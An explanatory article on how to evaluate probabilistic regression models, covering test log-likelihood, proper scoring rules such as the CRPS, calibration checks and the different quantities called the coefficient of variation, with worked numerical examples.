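# Evaluating probabilistic regression models: expected log-likelihood, calibration and the coefficient of variation against held-out measurements

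## What a probabilistic regression model states and how it is checked

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other information, such as blood pressure from a pulse signal or the diameter of a droplet from the flow rates that produce it. An ordinary regression model returns one number per case, which is still the standard approach according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025). A probabilistic regression model returns a probability distribution over the values the number might take, called the predictive distribution. It is usually summarized by a mean μ, the best single guess, and a standard deviation σ, the typical distance between the guess and the true value. Checking such a model means checking both the guesses and their stated uncertainties. The uncertainties are harder to check because nobody can measure them directly, so they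 have to be judged from many measurements of the predicted quantity.

Suppose a model that predicts the length of machined parts gives μ = 20 mm and σ = 1 mm for one part. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian (the bell curve), the 95% interval is about 18 to 22 mm. The part turns out to measure 21.5 mm. The error is 1.5 mm, and dividing it by σ gives the standardised error, z = (21.5 − 20)/1 = 1.5. This one measurement cannot show whether σ was right, because errors at least this large occur about 13% of the time if the right value is 1 mm and about 45% of the time if it is 2 mm. Distinguishing between the two values requires measurements of many parts.

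The difference matters when someone acts on the prediction. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who will prescribe a drug if some quantity in a patient exceeds a limit. The whole 95% interval for the predicted value lies above the limit, so the clinician starts treatment. If such intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician is more confident than the evidence allows and misjudges the risk of giving the drug to someone who does not need it.

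### Where σ comes from

Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to σ. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data, such as measurement noise or factors that affect the part's length but are not among the inputs. More data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, for instance because the training data contained very few long parts, and more or better data can reduce it.

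The most direct way to obtain σ is to give a neural network a variance output alongside its output for the mean. Since σ must be positive, the network usually produces a transformed version of it, such as the logarithm of the variance. Harris and colleagues point out that a single network of this kind captures only aleatoric uncertainty, because it uses one fixed set of fitted weights and does not account for uncertainty in them.

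An ensemble is a set of models, typically the same network trained several times from different random starting weights, and the disagreement between the members serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If each of M members supplies its own mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σ σₘ²

Harris and colleagues interpret the first term as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four networks produced the 20 mm prediction: two predicted 19.4 mm and two predicted 20.6 mm, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm. The first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.64, so the total is 1 and σ = 1 mm. The guide treats the combined distribution as Gaussian. Strictly, it is a mixture of Gaussians, which can have a different shape, but the mean and variance are correct either way. Pernot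 (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, warns that with fewer than ten ensemble members, the estimate of σ is so uncertain that it may be impossible to validate.

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution over the unknown function, so each prediction has a mean and a standard deviation without a second model to estimate the uncertainty. *Quantifying uncertainty in microbiome-based prediction using Gaussian processes with microbial community dissimilarities* uses one to predict people's age and body-mass index from their microbes. In a plot of predicted against measured values, the more accurate predictions tended to have smaller standard deviations.

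### Training, recalibration and test sets

None of these methods guarantees a σ of the right size, and fitting σ on the training data tends to make it too small. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022) argue that this happens because, when an output for σ is added to a network whose training errors are already very small, shrinking σ improves the fit to the training data. Errors on new cases are larger but σ stays small, so the model is overconfident, meaning that its errors are larger than the stated uncertainty. Levi and colleagues add that the opposite can also happen, depending on how the training goes.

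The usual repair is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's stated uncertainties using measurements that were not used in training. Levi and colleagues multiply every σ by one constant s, chosen to give the best log-likelihood on a recalibration set, and leave the means unchanged. Because s is fitted to the recalibration set, good agreement on that set is weak evidence that the uncertainties are right for other data. The recalibrated model therefore has to be evaluated on a test set whose measurements influenced neither the weights nor s.

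In the preprint of the same paper, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment on locating objects in photographs. They trained the network on COCO, a large general collection of labelled images. They then fitted s on about 6,000 images from KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, and ran the final check on about 1,500 other KITTI images containing 37,000 objects. The fitted s was between 1.1 and 1.2, so the original standard deviations were too small by roughly a tenth to a sixth.

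The names of these sets vary from paper to paper. Levi and colleagues call their test set a validation set. In their guide, Harris and colleagues use "validation set" for the data that help to detect overfitting and decide when to stop during training, and they call the recalibration set a calibration set. Whatever a set is called, its measurements are held out only if they had no influence on the model before it was tested on them.

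That influence can be indirect. In *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework*, Harispe, Gerard and Kler (2026) built an ensemble of 20 networks to predict droplet diameter in a microfluidic device. They trained candidate networks on different random splits of the data and kept only those with a mean percentage error of at most 7% on both their validation and test subsets. Because the test subsets helped select the members, they could no longer give an unbiased estimate of the ensemble's performance. The cases held out for one network were also training data for others. Harispe and colleagues recognise both problems and evaluate the ensemble on new data.

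### Accuracy, likelihood, calibration and spread

The most familiar figure in regression is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

where yᵢ is the measurement for case i and μᵢ the predicted mean. It gives the typical size of an error in the units of the measurement. Since σ appears nowhere in it, two models with the same means and wildly different uncertainties have the same RMSE. Something else has to test σ, which is why *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology*, for example, lists the coverage and average width of its prediction intervals separately from RMSE.

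The log-likelihood depends on how much probability density the model placed on the value that occurred. For the part that measured 21.5 mm, the Gaussian with μ = 20 mm and σ = 1 mm has a density of 0.13 per millimetre at that value. With σ = 0.5 mm the density would have been 0.009 per millimetre, about a fifteenth as much, so the narrower prediction would have scored much worse. The test log-likelihood is the average of the logarithm of this density over the held-out measurements. It estimates the expected log-likelihood, which is the same average over the true distribution of the data. Many papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead, so that lower is better, and some report a sum over the cases rather than an average.

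Calibration is the agreement between the size of a model's errors and its stated uncertainty. *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering* applies this to groups of predictions, where the average size of the error should correspond to the uncertainty stated for the group. Pernot's basic check is that the standardised errors z should have a variance of 1. Another check is coverage, the share of held-out measurements that fall inside intervals of a stated level, which should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. A model can pass such a check over the whole test set while σ is too small for some cases and too large for others, so a claim of calibration should specify whether it applies to the whole set or to each level of stated uncertainty. The latter is what ENCE, the expected normalised calibration error, examines. Some authors also use the word more broadly. Wibbeke,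 Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, include the accuracy of the predictions, so a model with inaccurate predictions would not meet their definition even if its uncertainties matched its errors.

Measures of spread describe how wide the predictive distributions are, or how much their widths differ from case to case. The average width is called sharpness. Pernot quotes the standard definition, in which sharpness is "a property exclusive to the forecasts", and concludes that it is barely relevant to validation. Measures of spread can be computed from the predictions alone, whereas log-likelihood and calibration also need the measured values (the labels). Papers often report all of these together without noting this difference. An appendix to *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*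 (2025) defines a sharpness score, a coefficient of variation and the NLL one after another, and only the NLL has a measured value in its formula.

### Four quantities with one name

In statistics, a coefficient of variation is a standard deviation divided by a mean. A probabilistic model produces several standard deviations and several means, and papers have used the same name for different combinations of them. An example with three parts shows how much the results can differ.

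| Part | μ (mm) | σ (mm) | Measured (mm) | Error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 20 | 1.0 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 30 | 1.5 | 29.0 | −1.0 |

Relative predictive spread belongs to a single prediction:

σ / |μ|

For part B it is 1/20, or 5%.
Parts A and C happen to have the same value, 0.5/10 and 1.5/30.

*In Silico Prediction of Cell Traction Forces* (2019) uses this ratio to express the uncertainty in a cell's traction force relative to the force's intensity. Its predictive distribution is log-normal (the logarithm of the force is Gaussian), so the ratio is √(exp(s²) − 1), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The location parameter cancels out. For other distributions, the ratio grows without limit as μ approaches zero, and it depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, a predicted temperature of 20 °C with σ = 1 °C has a relative spread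 of 5%, but the same prediction in kelvins has a relative spread of 0.34%.

Relative ensemble disagreement also belongs to one input, but its standard deviation is taken over the members' predictions:

√[ (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)² ] / |μ̄|

For part B, the four networks gave 19.4, 19.4, 20.6 and 20.6 mm. The standard deviation is 0.6 mm, which is 3% of the 20 mm mean.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M gives 3.5%, and the difference is noticeable when there are few members. Both figures are lower than the 5% above because they leave out each network's own predicted uncertainty of 0.8 mm. Harispe and colleagues use this ratio for droplets because the diameters span a wide range, and the same absolute disagreement matters more for a small droplet than for a large one. They warn that the ratio measures neither the error nor the physical variability of the droplets, and that a low value does not guarantee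 accuracy, since all the members may share a bias.

Uncertainty dispersion, c_v, belongs to a whole test set of T cases. It measures how much the stated standard deviations differ from one another, with σ̄ as their average:

c_v = √[ Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)² / (T − 1) ] / σ̄

The three values 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 mm have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
So c_v = 0.5.

Levi and colleagues report this coefficient alongside ENCE. Multiplying every σ by the same constant does not change it, and in their road-scene experiment it was between 0.26 and 0.40 for the four box coordinates both before and after recalibration. Harispe and colleagues use c_v for the disagreement between ensemble members, so the symbol alone does not identify the quantity.

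The fourth quantity, CV(RMSE), is the RMSE divided by the mean measurement ȳ:

CV(RMSE) = RMSE / ȳ

For the three parts the RMSE is 1.08 mm and the mean measurement is 20 mm.
The ratio is 5.4%.

CV(RMSE) is a relative error that uses labels. It is common in building energy work, where ASHRAE Guideline 14 recommends it and engineers use it to compare simulated consumption with utility bills. *Suitability of ASHRAE guideline 14 metrics for calibration* tests how well it and a related metric serve that purpose. In that field, "calibration" means adjusting a simulation to fit a real building and does not involve σ.

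Changing one column of the table at a time shows how the four quantities differ. If the model had stated σ = 1 mm for every part, c_v would fall to zero, the relative predictive spreads would become 10%, 5% and 3.3%, and CV(RMSE) would stay at 5.4%. If the σ column stayed the same but part C measured 45 mm, an error of ten stated standard deviations, CV(RMSE) would rise to 34% and the other three would not change.

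## What the expected log-likelihood measures

Unlike those four ratios, the log-likelihood depends on σ and on the measurements together.

Write p(y) for the predictive density and f(y) for the true density of the measurement, which nobody knows. The expected log-likelihood is

elpd = ∫ f(y) log p(y) dy

Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, call this average the expected log predictive density, hence the abbreviation. In regression, both densities depend on the inputs x, so the average also runs over the inputs. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

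Since f is unknown, the test log-likelihood over n held-out measurements serves as the estimate:

TLL = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that this average converges to the elpd as the test set grows, if the measurements are independent draws from the true distribution and the elpd is finite. This holds even if the model is wrong.

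*Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) uses data simulated from a known model to show how a fitted model's score on its training data can overstate how well it predicts new data. The fitted model scored 0.03 nats per point better than the true model on the 20 points used for fitting, but 0.21 nats per point worse on 2,000 new points, about half of which were outside the range of the original inputs.

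### Distance from the true distribution

The expected log-likelihood is closely tied to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The derivation takes one line, splitting the logarithm of a ratio:

KL(f ‖ p) = ∫ f(y) log [f(y)/p(y)] dy = ∫ f(y) log f(y) dy − elpd

The remaining integral is minus the entropy of f, written H(f), so

elpd = −H(f) − KL(f ‖ p)

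The entropy H(f) measures how unpredictable the measurements are, and no model can change it. If the lengths of machined parts scatter around their predictable values with a Gaussian standard deviation of 1 mm, the entropy is ½ log(2πe), or 1.42 nats, and even a perfect model has an expected log-likelihood of −1.42. The KL divergence does depend on the model. Its absolute size is unknown because H(f) is unknown, but H(f) is the same for every model of the same data, so if one model's expected log-likelihood is 0.3 nats higher than another's, its KL divergence is 0.3 nats lower.

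It remains to show that the divergence cannot be negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Applied to p/f, this gives

−KL(f ‖ p) = ∫ f log(p/f) dy ≤ log ∫ f · (p/f) dy ≤ log 1 = 0

Equality holds only when p and f are the same distribution, so the expected log-likelihood has a single maximum, at the true distribution. A score with this property is strictly proper. If other distributions can score as well as the true one but no better, the score is proper but not strictly proper. Squared error is an example, since it is lowest at the true mean whatever the model's σ.

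Regression needs slightly more than this, because each input has its own true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review a theorem that covers this case. With a strictly proper score, the average over inputs is best only if the predictive distribution is right at essentially every input, so getting the overall spread of the labels right is not enough.

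A score can combine error and uncertainty in a plausible way and still fail the test. Lindgren discusses the example (y − μ)² + σ². Its expected value is lowest when μ is the true mean and σ is zero, so a modeller who minimised it would claim certainty.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that averaging the density itself, without the logarithm, also fails, because a wrong distribution can score higher than the true one. If the measurements follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, predicting that Gaussian gives an average density of 0.28. Predicting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.38, although 62% of the measurements fall outside that range, where its density is zero. With the logarithm, a single measurement outside the range makes the uniform distribution's score infinitely bad.

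### Only the density at the measured value counts

The log score is also local: it depends on the predictive distribution only through its density at the value that occurred. It is essentially the only local score among smooth proper scores for a continuous quantity. Let s(p(y)) be any smooth score that uses only this density. For the score to be proper, its average ∫ f(y) s(p(y)) dy must be highest at p = f among all densities that integrate to 1. This requires f(y) s′(f(y)) to have the same value at every y, so s′(u) must be proportional to 1/u, the slope of the logarithm.

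Whether locality is desirable is less clear. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that are sensitive to distance. For example, two forecasts might have the same density at 21.5 mm, the measured length of a part, but one has most of its remaining probability between 21 and 22 mm and the other has most of it near 5 mm. Their log scores for this part are identical. Over many parts, the second forecast would score worse if its probability near 5 mm is misplaced, but a small test set may not show this.

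### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian predictive distribution the negative log-likelihood of one measurement is

NLL = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term is a constant, 0.92. The second, log σ, grows with the stated uncertainty, so it penalises vague predictions. The last term, z²/2, is half the squared standardised error and grows when the error is large compared with σ. Lowering σ reduces log σ but increases z²/2.

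Part B in the earlier table, with σ = 1 mm and an error of 1.5 mm, has an NLL of 0.92 + 0 + 1.13 = 2.04. The NLL would be 4.73 with σ = 0.5 mm and 1.89 with σ = 2 mm. For this part alone, the NLL is lowest when σ is 1.5 mm, the size of the error. Over a whole set of measurements with a common σ, the best σ² is the mean squared error.

The price of a wrong σ follows from the same formula. Let the mean be correct and the true standard deviation be σ₀, and let the model state rσ₀. The average of (y − μ)² is σ₀², so the expected NLL is ½ log(2π) + log(rσ₀) + 1/(2r²). Subtracting the value at r = 1 leaves

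excess = log r + 1/(2r²) − ½

which is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. Stating half the true standard deviation costs 0.81 nats per measurement, and stating twice the true value costs 0.32. Overconfidence is more expensive because 1/(2r²) rises steeply as r falls toward zero, whereas log r climbs slowly. Small mistakes are cheap in both directions: close to r = 1 the excess is about (r − 1)², so a σ that is wrong by 10% costs only about 0.01 nats.

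Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that misjudging the scale produces an asymmetry in the same direction for several other families, including the exponential, Laplace and Weibull, but in the opposite direction for the inverse gamma. This asymmetry is consistent with strict propriety, which requires only that the true distribution alone achieve the best expected score and doesn't determine how imperfect forecasts rank against one another.

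Errors in the mean affect the same term. If the predicted mean is off by b true standard deviations, the excess becomes log r + (1 + b²)/(2r²) − ½, which follows from an expectation that Lindgren works out. The best r is then √(1 + b²) instead of 1. If every predicted mean is off by one σ₀, the best stated σ is 1.41σ₀, and the excess is still 0.35 nats. A model with perfect means that doubles every σ has a similar excess of 0.32 nats. The NLL alone cannot distinguish the two faults, although recalibration would completely repair the doubled σ. RMSE would distinguish them, and it can also rank two models in the opposite order to the log-likelihood, as Deshpande and colleagues show by experiment.

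### Large errors and the CRPS

A Gaussian's negative log-likelihood (NLL) grows with the square of the error. If an error is z times the predicted standard deviation σ, it contributes z²/2 nats, which is 50 nats for z = 10. In a set of 100 measurements with otherwise perfect predictions, one such error raises the average NLL by about 0.5, a larger increase than doubling σ for all 100 would cause. In Lindgren's simulation, a few test points accounted for most of the simplest model's penalty.

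A large penalty for a single outlying measurement is sometimes justified. A Gaussian model gives an error of at least ten standard deviations a probability of about 10⁻²³, so if the measurement is sound, the model's tails are badly wrong. But a mistyped label can produce the same penalty without any fault in the model. Much of the penalty's severity comes from the Gaussian shape rather than the logarithm. For an error of ten times its scale, a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom would have a negative log-likelihood of 9.1, against 50.9 for the standard Gaussian.

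The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares cumulative distributions. Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the value is at most t. Had the forecaster known the measurement y in advance, this curve would have been a step from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS is the integrated squared gap between the curve and the step:

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1{y ≤ t}]² dt

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

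CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the measurement, and the second is a correction for the forecast's own spread. Lower is better, and the score has the units of the measurement. If the forecast is a single number, it reduces to the absolute error. For a Gaussian, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form, which with the sign set so that lower is better reads

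CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. When the error is large it is close to |y − μ| − σ/√π, so it grows in proportion to the error.

The three parts show how differently NLL and CRPS respond to a large error. As measured, their average NLL is 1.44 and their average CRPS is 0.63 mm. If part C had measured 45 mm instead of 29 mm, an error of ten stated standard deviations, the average NLL would be 18.0 and the average CRPS 5.2 mm. At 60 mm, where the error is twice as large, the average NLL would be 68 and the average CRPS 10.2 mm.

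The CRPS penalizes outliers less than the log-likelihood does, but it penalizes overstating the standard deviation more than understating it by the same factor, whereas the log-likelihood does the reverse. The table gives the expected penalty for stating r times the true standard deviation when the true distribution is Gaussian and the predicted mean is correct.

| Stated σ / true σ | Log score, excess in nats | CRPS, excess as a fraction of the true σ |
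|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6.11 | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

If one forecast is too narrow and another is too wide by the same factor, the wide one gets the better log score and the narrow one gets the better CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the CRPS result for every scale family, and they find traces of both tendencies in real competitions. Among the leading entries in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and the M5 competition on retail sales, forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and those with narrow distributions did at least as well under the CRPS. A developer who selects models by CRPS should therefore check for overconfidence.

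Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, raises a stronger objection. For any forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the measurement falls at the median, even if the forecast has almost no density there. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and +2, has a density of 0.20 at y = 2 and 0.05 at y = 0, between the peaks. Yet its CRPS is 1.12 for a measurement of 2 and 0.73 for a measurement of 0. The CRPS is still strictly proper, since that property concerns the average score over the true distribution, but a single score can be hard to defend when the forecast has two peaks.

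The CRPS and the log score also weight cases differently when σ varies. A perfect Gaussian forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56σ, so the cases with the largest uncertainty contribute most to the average. Part C, with σ = 1.5 mm, would count three times as much as part A, with σ = 0.5 mm. Misjudging σ by a given factor worsens the expected log score by the same amount for both parts.

Du concludes that any evaluation should include the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology, and say its advantages include needing no density and working directly with simulated outcomes. They also stress that proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data, so the choice should depend on the application. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, is not designed for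 a single application, so it reports a set of proper scores. For checking whether σ is the right size, the log score has the advantage that it heavily penalizes a σ that is much too small. The CRPS is a useful second check when a few extreme errors may have determined the result.

### Units and baselines

Whether a test log-likelihood of −1.44 is good depends on how hard the quantity is to predict, which the entropy term measures, and on the unit of measurement. A density is a probability per unit, so if a part's length has a density of 130 per metre at some value, it has a density of 0.13 per millimetre at the same value. Changing the labels from metres to millimetres therefore lowers the log-likelihood of every measurement by log 1000, or about 6.91, although the forecasts have not changed. This is also why an NLL can be negative. The three parts' NLL of 1.44 in millimetres becomes −5.47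 in metres.

Standardising the labels before training has the same effect, but is easier to miss. If the labels have a standard deviation of 8 mm, dividing by it raises the log-likelihood by log 8, or 2.08. Two papers that use the same data set can therefore report quite different figures for equally good models.

Du shows that any smooth one-to-one change of variable adds the same amount to every model's log score on a given measurement, so the differences between models do not change. The CRPS lacks this property. In one of Du's examples, the CRPS ranking of two wind speed forecasts reverses at a measured speed of 11.5. When the same forecasts are expressed as wind power, which depends on the cube of speed, the ranking reverses at a value equivalent to a speed of about 11.9. For a measurement between these two speeds, which forecast scores better depends on whether the CRPS is computed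 on speed or power.

The remedy is to compare the model with a simple baseline on the same measurements. The usual baseline is a forecast that ignores the inputs, such as a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the training labels. Meteorologists call its counterpart the climatological forecast. Suppose the training parts had a mean length of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 8 mm. This baseline has an average NLL of 3.50 on the three test parts, so the model is better by 2.06 nats. The exponential of 2.06 is 7.9, so the model typically gave the measured value about eight times the density the baseline did. In base-2 logarithms the gain is 3.0 bits, where each bit represents a doubling of the density. The gain would be the same if the lengths were in metres.

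A second baseline, which keeps the model's means but uses σ = 1 mm for every part, can show where the gain comes from. Its average NLL is 1.50. Of the 2.06 nats gained over the first baseline, 2.00 therefore came from better means with a suitable overall σ, and only 0.06 from varying σ between parts. Three parts are far too few for the 0.06 to be meaningful, but the calculation is the same for a larger test set. A model can gain a lot over the first baseline even if its case-by-case uncertainties contribute almost nothing.

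The model and the baseline must be scored on exactly the same cases. Otherwise, Gneiting and Raftery warn, differences in how predictable the cases are get mixed up with differences in skill. The comparison should also use the difference between the two scores rather than their ratio. Subtracting the score of a baseline fixed in advance removes an amount that the model cannot influence, so the result remains proper. Skill scores that divide by the baseline's performance are generally improper. With the log score, a plain ratio also changes with the units of measurement. Dividing the model's NLL by the baseline's gives 0.41 in millimetres and 1.6 in metres. Whether a difference stands out from sampling noise depends on its size relative to its standard error, which depends on the number of independent measurements.

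Even when a model is compared with a baseline, its log-likelihood can be inflated because recorded measurements are rounded. Suppose a workshop records lengths to the nearest millimetre. A model could keep the same probability for each whole number but concentrate it in a spike a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Its density at every recorded value would rise a thousandfold, and its log-likelihood by 6.91 nats per measurement, with no improvement in prediction. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty. Evaluators can avoid it by scoring the probability of each recorded value instead of the density, or by using a score based on cumulative distributions, such as the CRPS.

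### Averaging over data and averaging over models

"Expected log-likelihood" has a second meaning, and confusing the two can considerably change an ensemble's reported score. So far, the expectation has been over new measurements. In variational inference, a method for approximating the uncertainty in a model's parameters, the expectation is over the parameters. The method fits a simple distribution q over the parameters by maximising the average log-likelihood of the training data under q, minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. Papers in that field call the first term the expected log-likelihood.

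The distinction matters on test data as well. For an ensemble of M members with predictive densities pₘ, there are two natural calculations for a measurement y:

log of the average density = log [ (1/M) Σ pₘ(y) ]

average of the log densities = (1/M) Σ log pₘ(y)

If two members predict Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −2 and +2, and the measurement is y = 2, their densities at y are 0.00013 and 0.399. The average density is 0.1995, and its logarithm is −1.61. The logarithms of the two densities are −8.92 and −0.92, and their average is −4.92.

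The log of the average density, −1.61, is the score of the ensemble's forecast. When the members have equal weight, that forecast is the mixture of their distributions, which has a density of 0.1995 at the measured value. Gelman and colleagues define the predictive density of a Bayesian model in the same way, averaging the density over draws from the posterior distribution of the parameters before taking the logarithm. The other figure, −4.92, is the expected score of a single member picked at random and used alone.

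By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average density. The two are equal only when all members give the measured value the same density, and the gap tends to widen as the members disagree more. Reporting the average of the logs therefore makes an ensemble look worst on the inputs where its disagreement, the epistemic part of σ, was supposed to help.

Harris and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian, which gives a third figure. In this example the Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5, so its log density at y = 2 is −2.12. At y = 0 it scores higher than the mixture, −1.72 against −2.92, because it has more density between the peaks. The score should come from the Gaussian if the user will receive only μ and σ and treat them as a Gaussian, and from the mixture if the user will receive the full mixture.

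## What calibration and predictive spread measure

The log-likelihood combines errors in the mean and in σ into one number, so it does not show a developer which to fix. Calibration checks compare the prediction errors with the predicted σs. Some checks pool the whole test set, and a model can pass those even if its σs are random numbers. Others compare errors with σs only among cases with similar σs.

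### Calibration over the whole test set

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) defines calibration by quantiles. The p-quantile of a predictive distribution is the value that the measurement should fall below with probability p. A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the measurements in a large test set falls at or below their predicted p-quantiles.

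The check computes u = F(y) for each case, which is the probability the model gave to a value no higher than the measurement. Part B in the earlier example measured 1.5 standard deviations above its predicted mean, so its u is 0.93. For parts A and C, u is 0.16 and 0.25. Over many parts, the values of u should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A calibration curve plots the share of cases with u ≤ p against p, and a calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, explain how to read departures from it. If σ is too small, too many measurements land in the tails of their distributions, so the curve runs above the diagonal at low p and below it at high p. If σ is too large, the pattern reverses. The area between the curve and the diagonal, called the miscalibration area, summarizes the plot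 in one number.

Coverage uses part of the same information. A measurement lies inside the central 95% interval when u is between 0.025 and 0.975. Coverage can therefore be right even when the quantiles are wrong, for instance if every miss lies above the interval.

Many models report only μ and σ and make no claim about the shape of the distribution. If σ is right, the squared error averages σ², so the standardised errors should satisfy

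(1/n) Σ zᵢ² = 1

A mean z² above 1 means that the errors are larger than the model predicted. *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Allison, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) calls a mean z² of 1 weak calibration, and agreement between predicted and observed percentiles strong calibration. The paper checks the mean z² separately because some approximate Gaussian processes fell well short of weak calibration, and this was not evident from the squared error or the NLL.

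A similar test compares the average squared error with the average σ², but it is easier to pass by accident. For the three parts, both averages are 1.17 mm², while the mean z² is 1.23. Swapping the σs of parts A and C would leave both averages unchanged but raise the mean z² to 2.12, because only z compares each error with its own σ. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) applied both tests to nine published sets of chemistry and materials predictions, and the two tests led to different conclusions for five of them. Pernot recommends the mean z² because a few very large σs can dominate the average σ², whereas such cases usually contribute little to the mean z².

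A few large errors can dominate the mean z². Pernot simulated perfectly calibrated models whose standardised errors followed Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom they have. With fewer than six degrees of freedom, the usual confidence intervals for the mean z² became unreliable. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, the 95% intervals included the correct value of 1 in only 65% of data sets.

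Coverage is less sensitive to heavy tails than the mean z². *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) shows that the interval μ ± 1.96σ covers between 94.5% and 95.5% of the measurements for any Student-t distribution with more than three degrees of freedom, provided σ is the true standard deviation. Among 33 sets of predicted materials properties, 23 were suitable for the coverage test and only 17 for the mean z² test. Heavy tails put more cases both far from the mean and close to it, and these two effects nearly cancel at about two standard deviations, but not at other levels. In all 33 sets, the interval of one standard deviation covered more than its target of 67%.

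### Random widths that pass the quantile test

All of these checks average over cases, so overstated uncertainties can compensate for understated ones. Suppose every part's length has a true standard deviation of 1 mm around its predicted mean, but the model's predicted standard deviation is 0.8 mm for a random half of the parts and 1.51 mm for the rest. The mean z² is 1, and the 95% intervals cover 94% of the measurements overall, but they cover 88% for the parts assigned 0.8 mm and 99.7% for the others.

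Levi and colleagues give an example in which the cancellation is exact at every quantile:

1. The measurement y follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the inputs.
2. For each case, the model draws a random number w from the same Gaussian, independently of y, and sets γ = |w|.
3. Its forecast is a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with width γ. (The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with tails so heavy that it has no finite mean or variance.)

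The forecast's cumulative probability at y is u = C(y/γ), where C is the cumulative distribution of a Cauchy with width 1. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables has this Cauchy distribution. Taking the absolute value of w doesn't change the distribution, because y is as likely to be positive as negative. Therefore u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For every p, a share p of the measurements falls below the predicted p-quantile, so the calibration is perfect even though the widths are noise.

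Levi and colleagues note that the same defect could arise without a Cauchy distribution, if the forecast were Gaussian and the measurements came from a less familiar distribution. They also note that the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues can make practically any forecaster pass the calibration test. The method finds an increasing function that makes the observed values of u evenly spread, and such a function exists whether or not the widths are related to the errors.

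The random widths lower the expected log-likelihood by 0.48 nats per measurement. It is −1.90 for the Cauchy forecasts and −1.42 for a model that always predicts the standard Gaussian, even though both pass the quantile test equally well.

### Calibration at each stated σ

Levi and colleagues propose a stricter definition, which requires the errors to match the uncertainty at every level of σ:

E[(y − μ)² | σ] = σ²

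Among parts with a stated σ of 0.8 mm, the mean squared error should be 0.64 mm², and among those with 1.51 mm it should be 2.28 mm². In the example above, both groups have a mean squared error of 1 mm², so the model fails this test.

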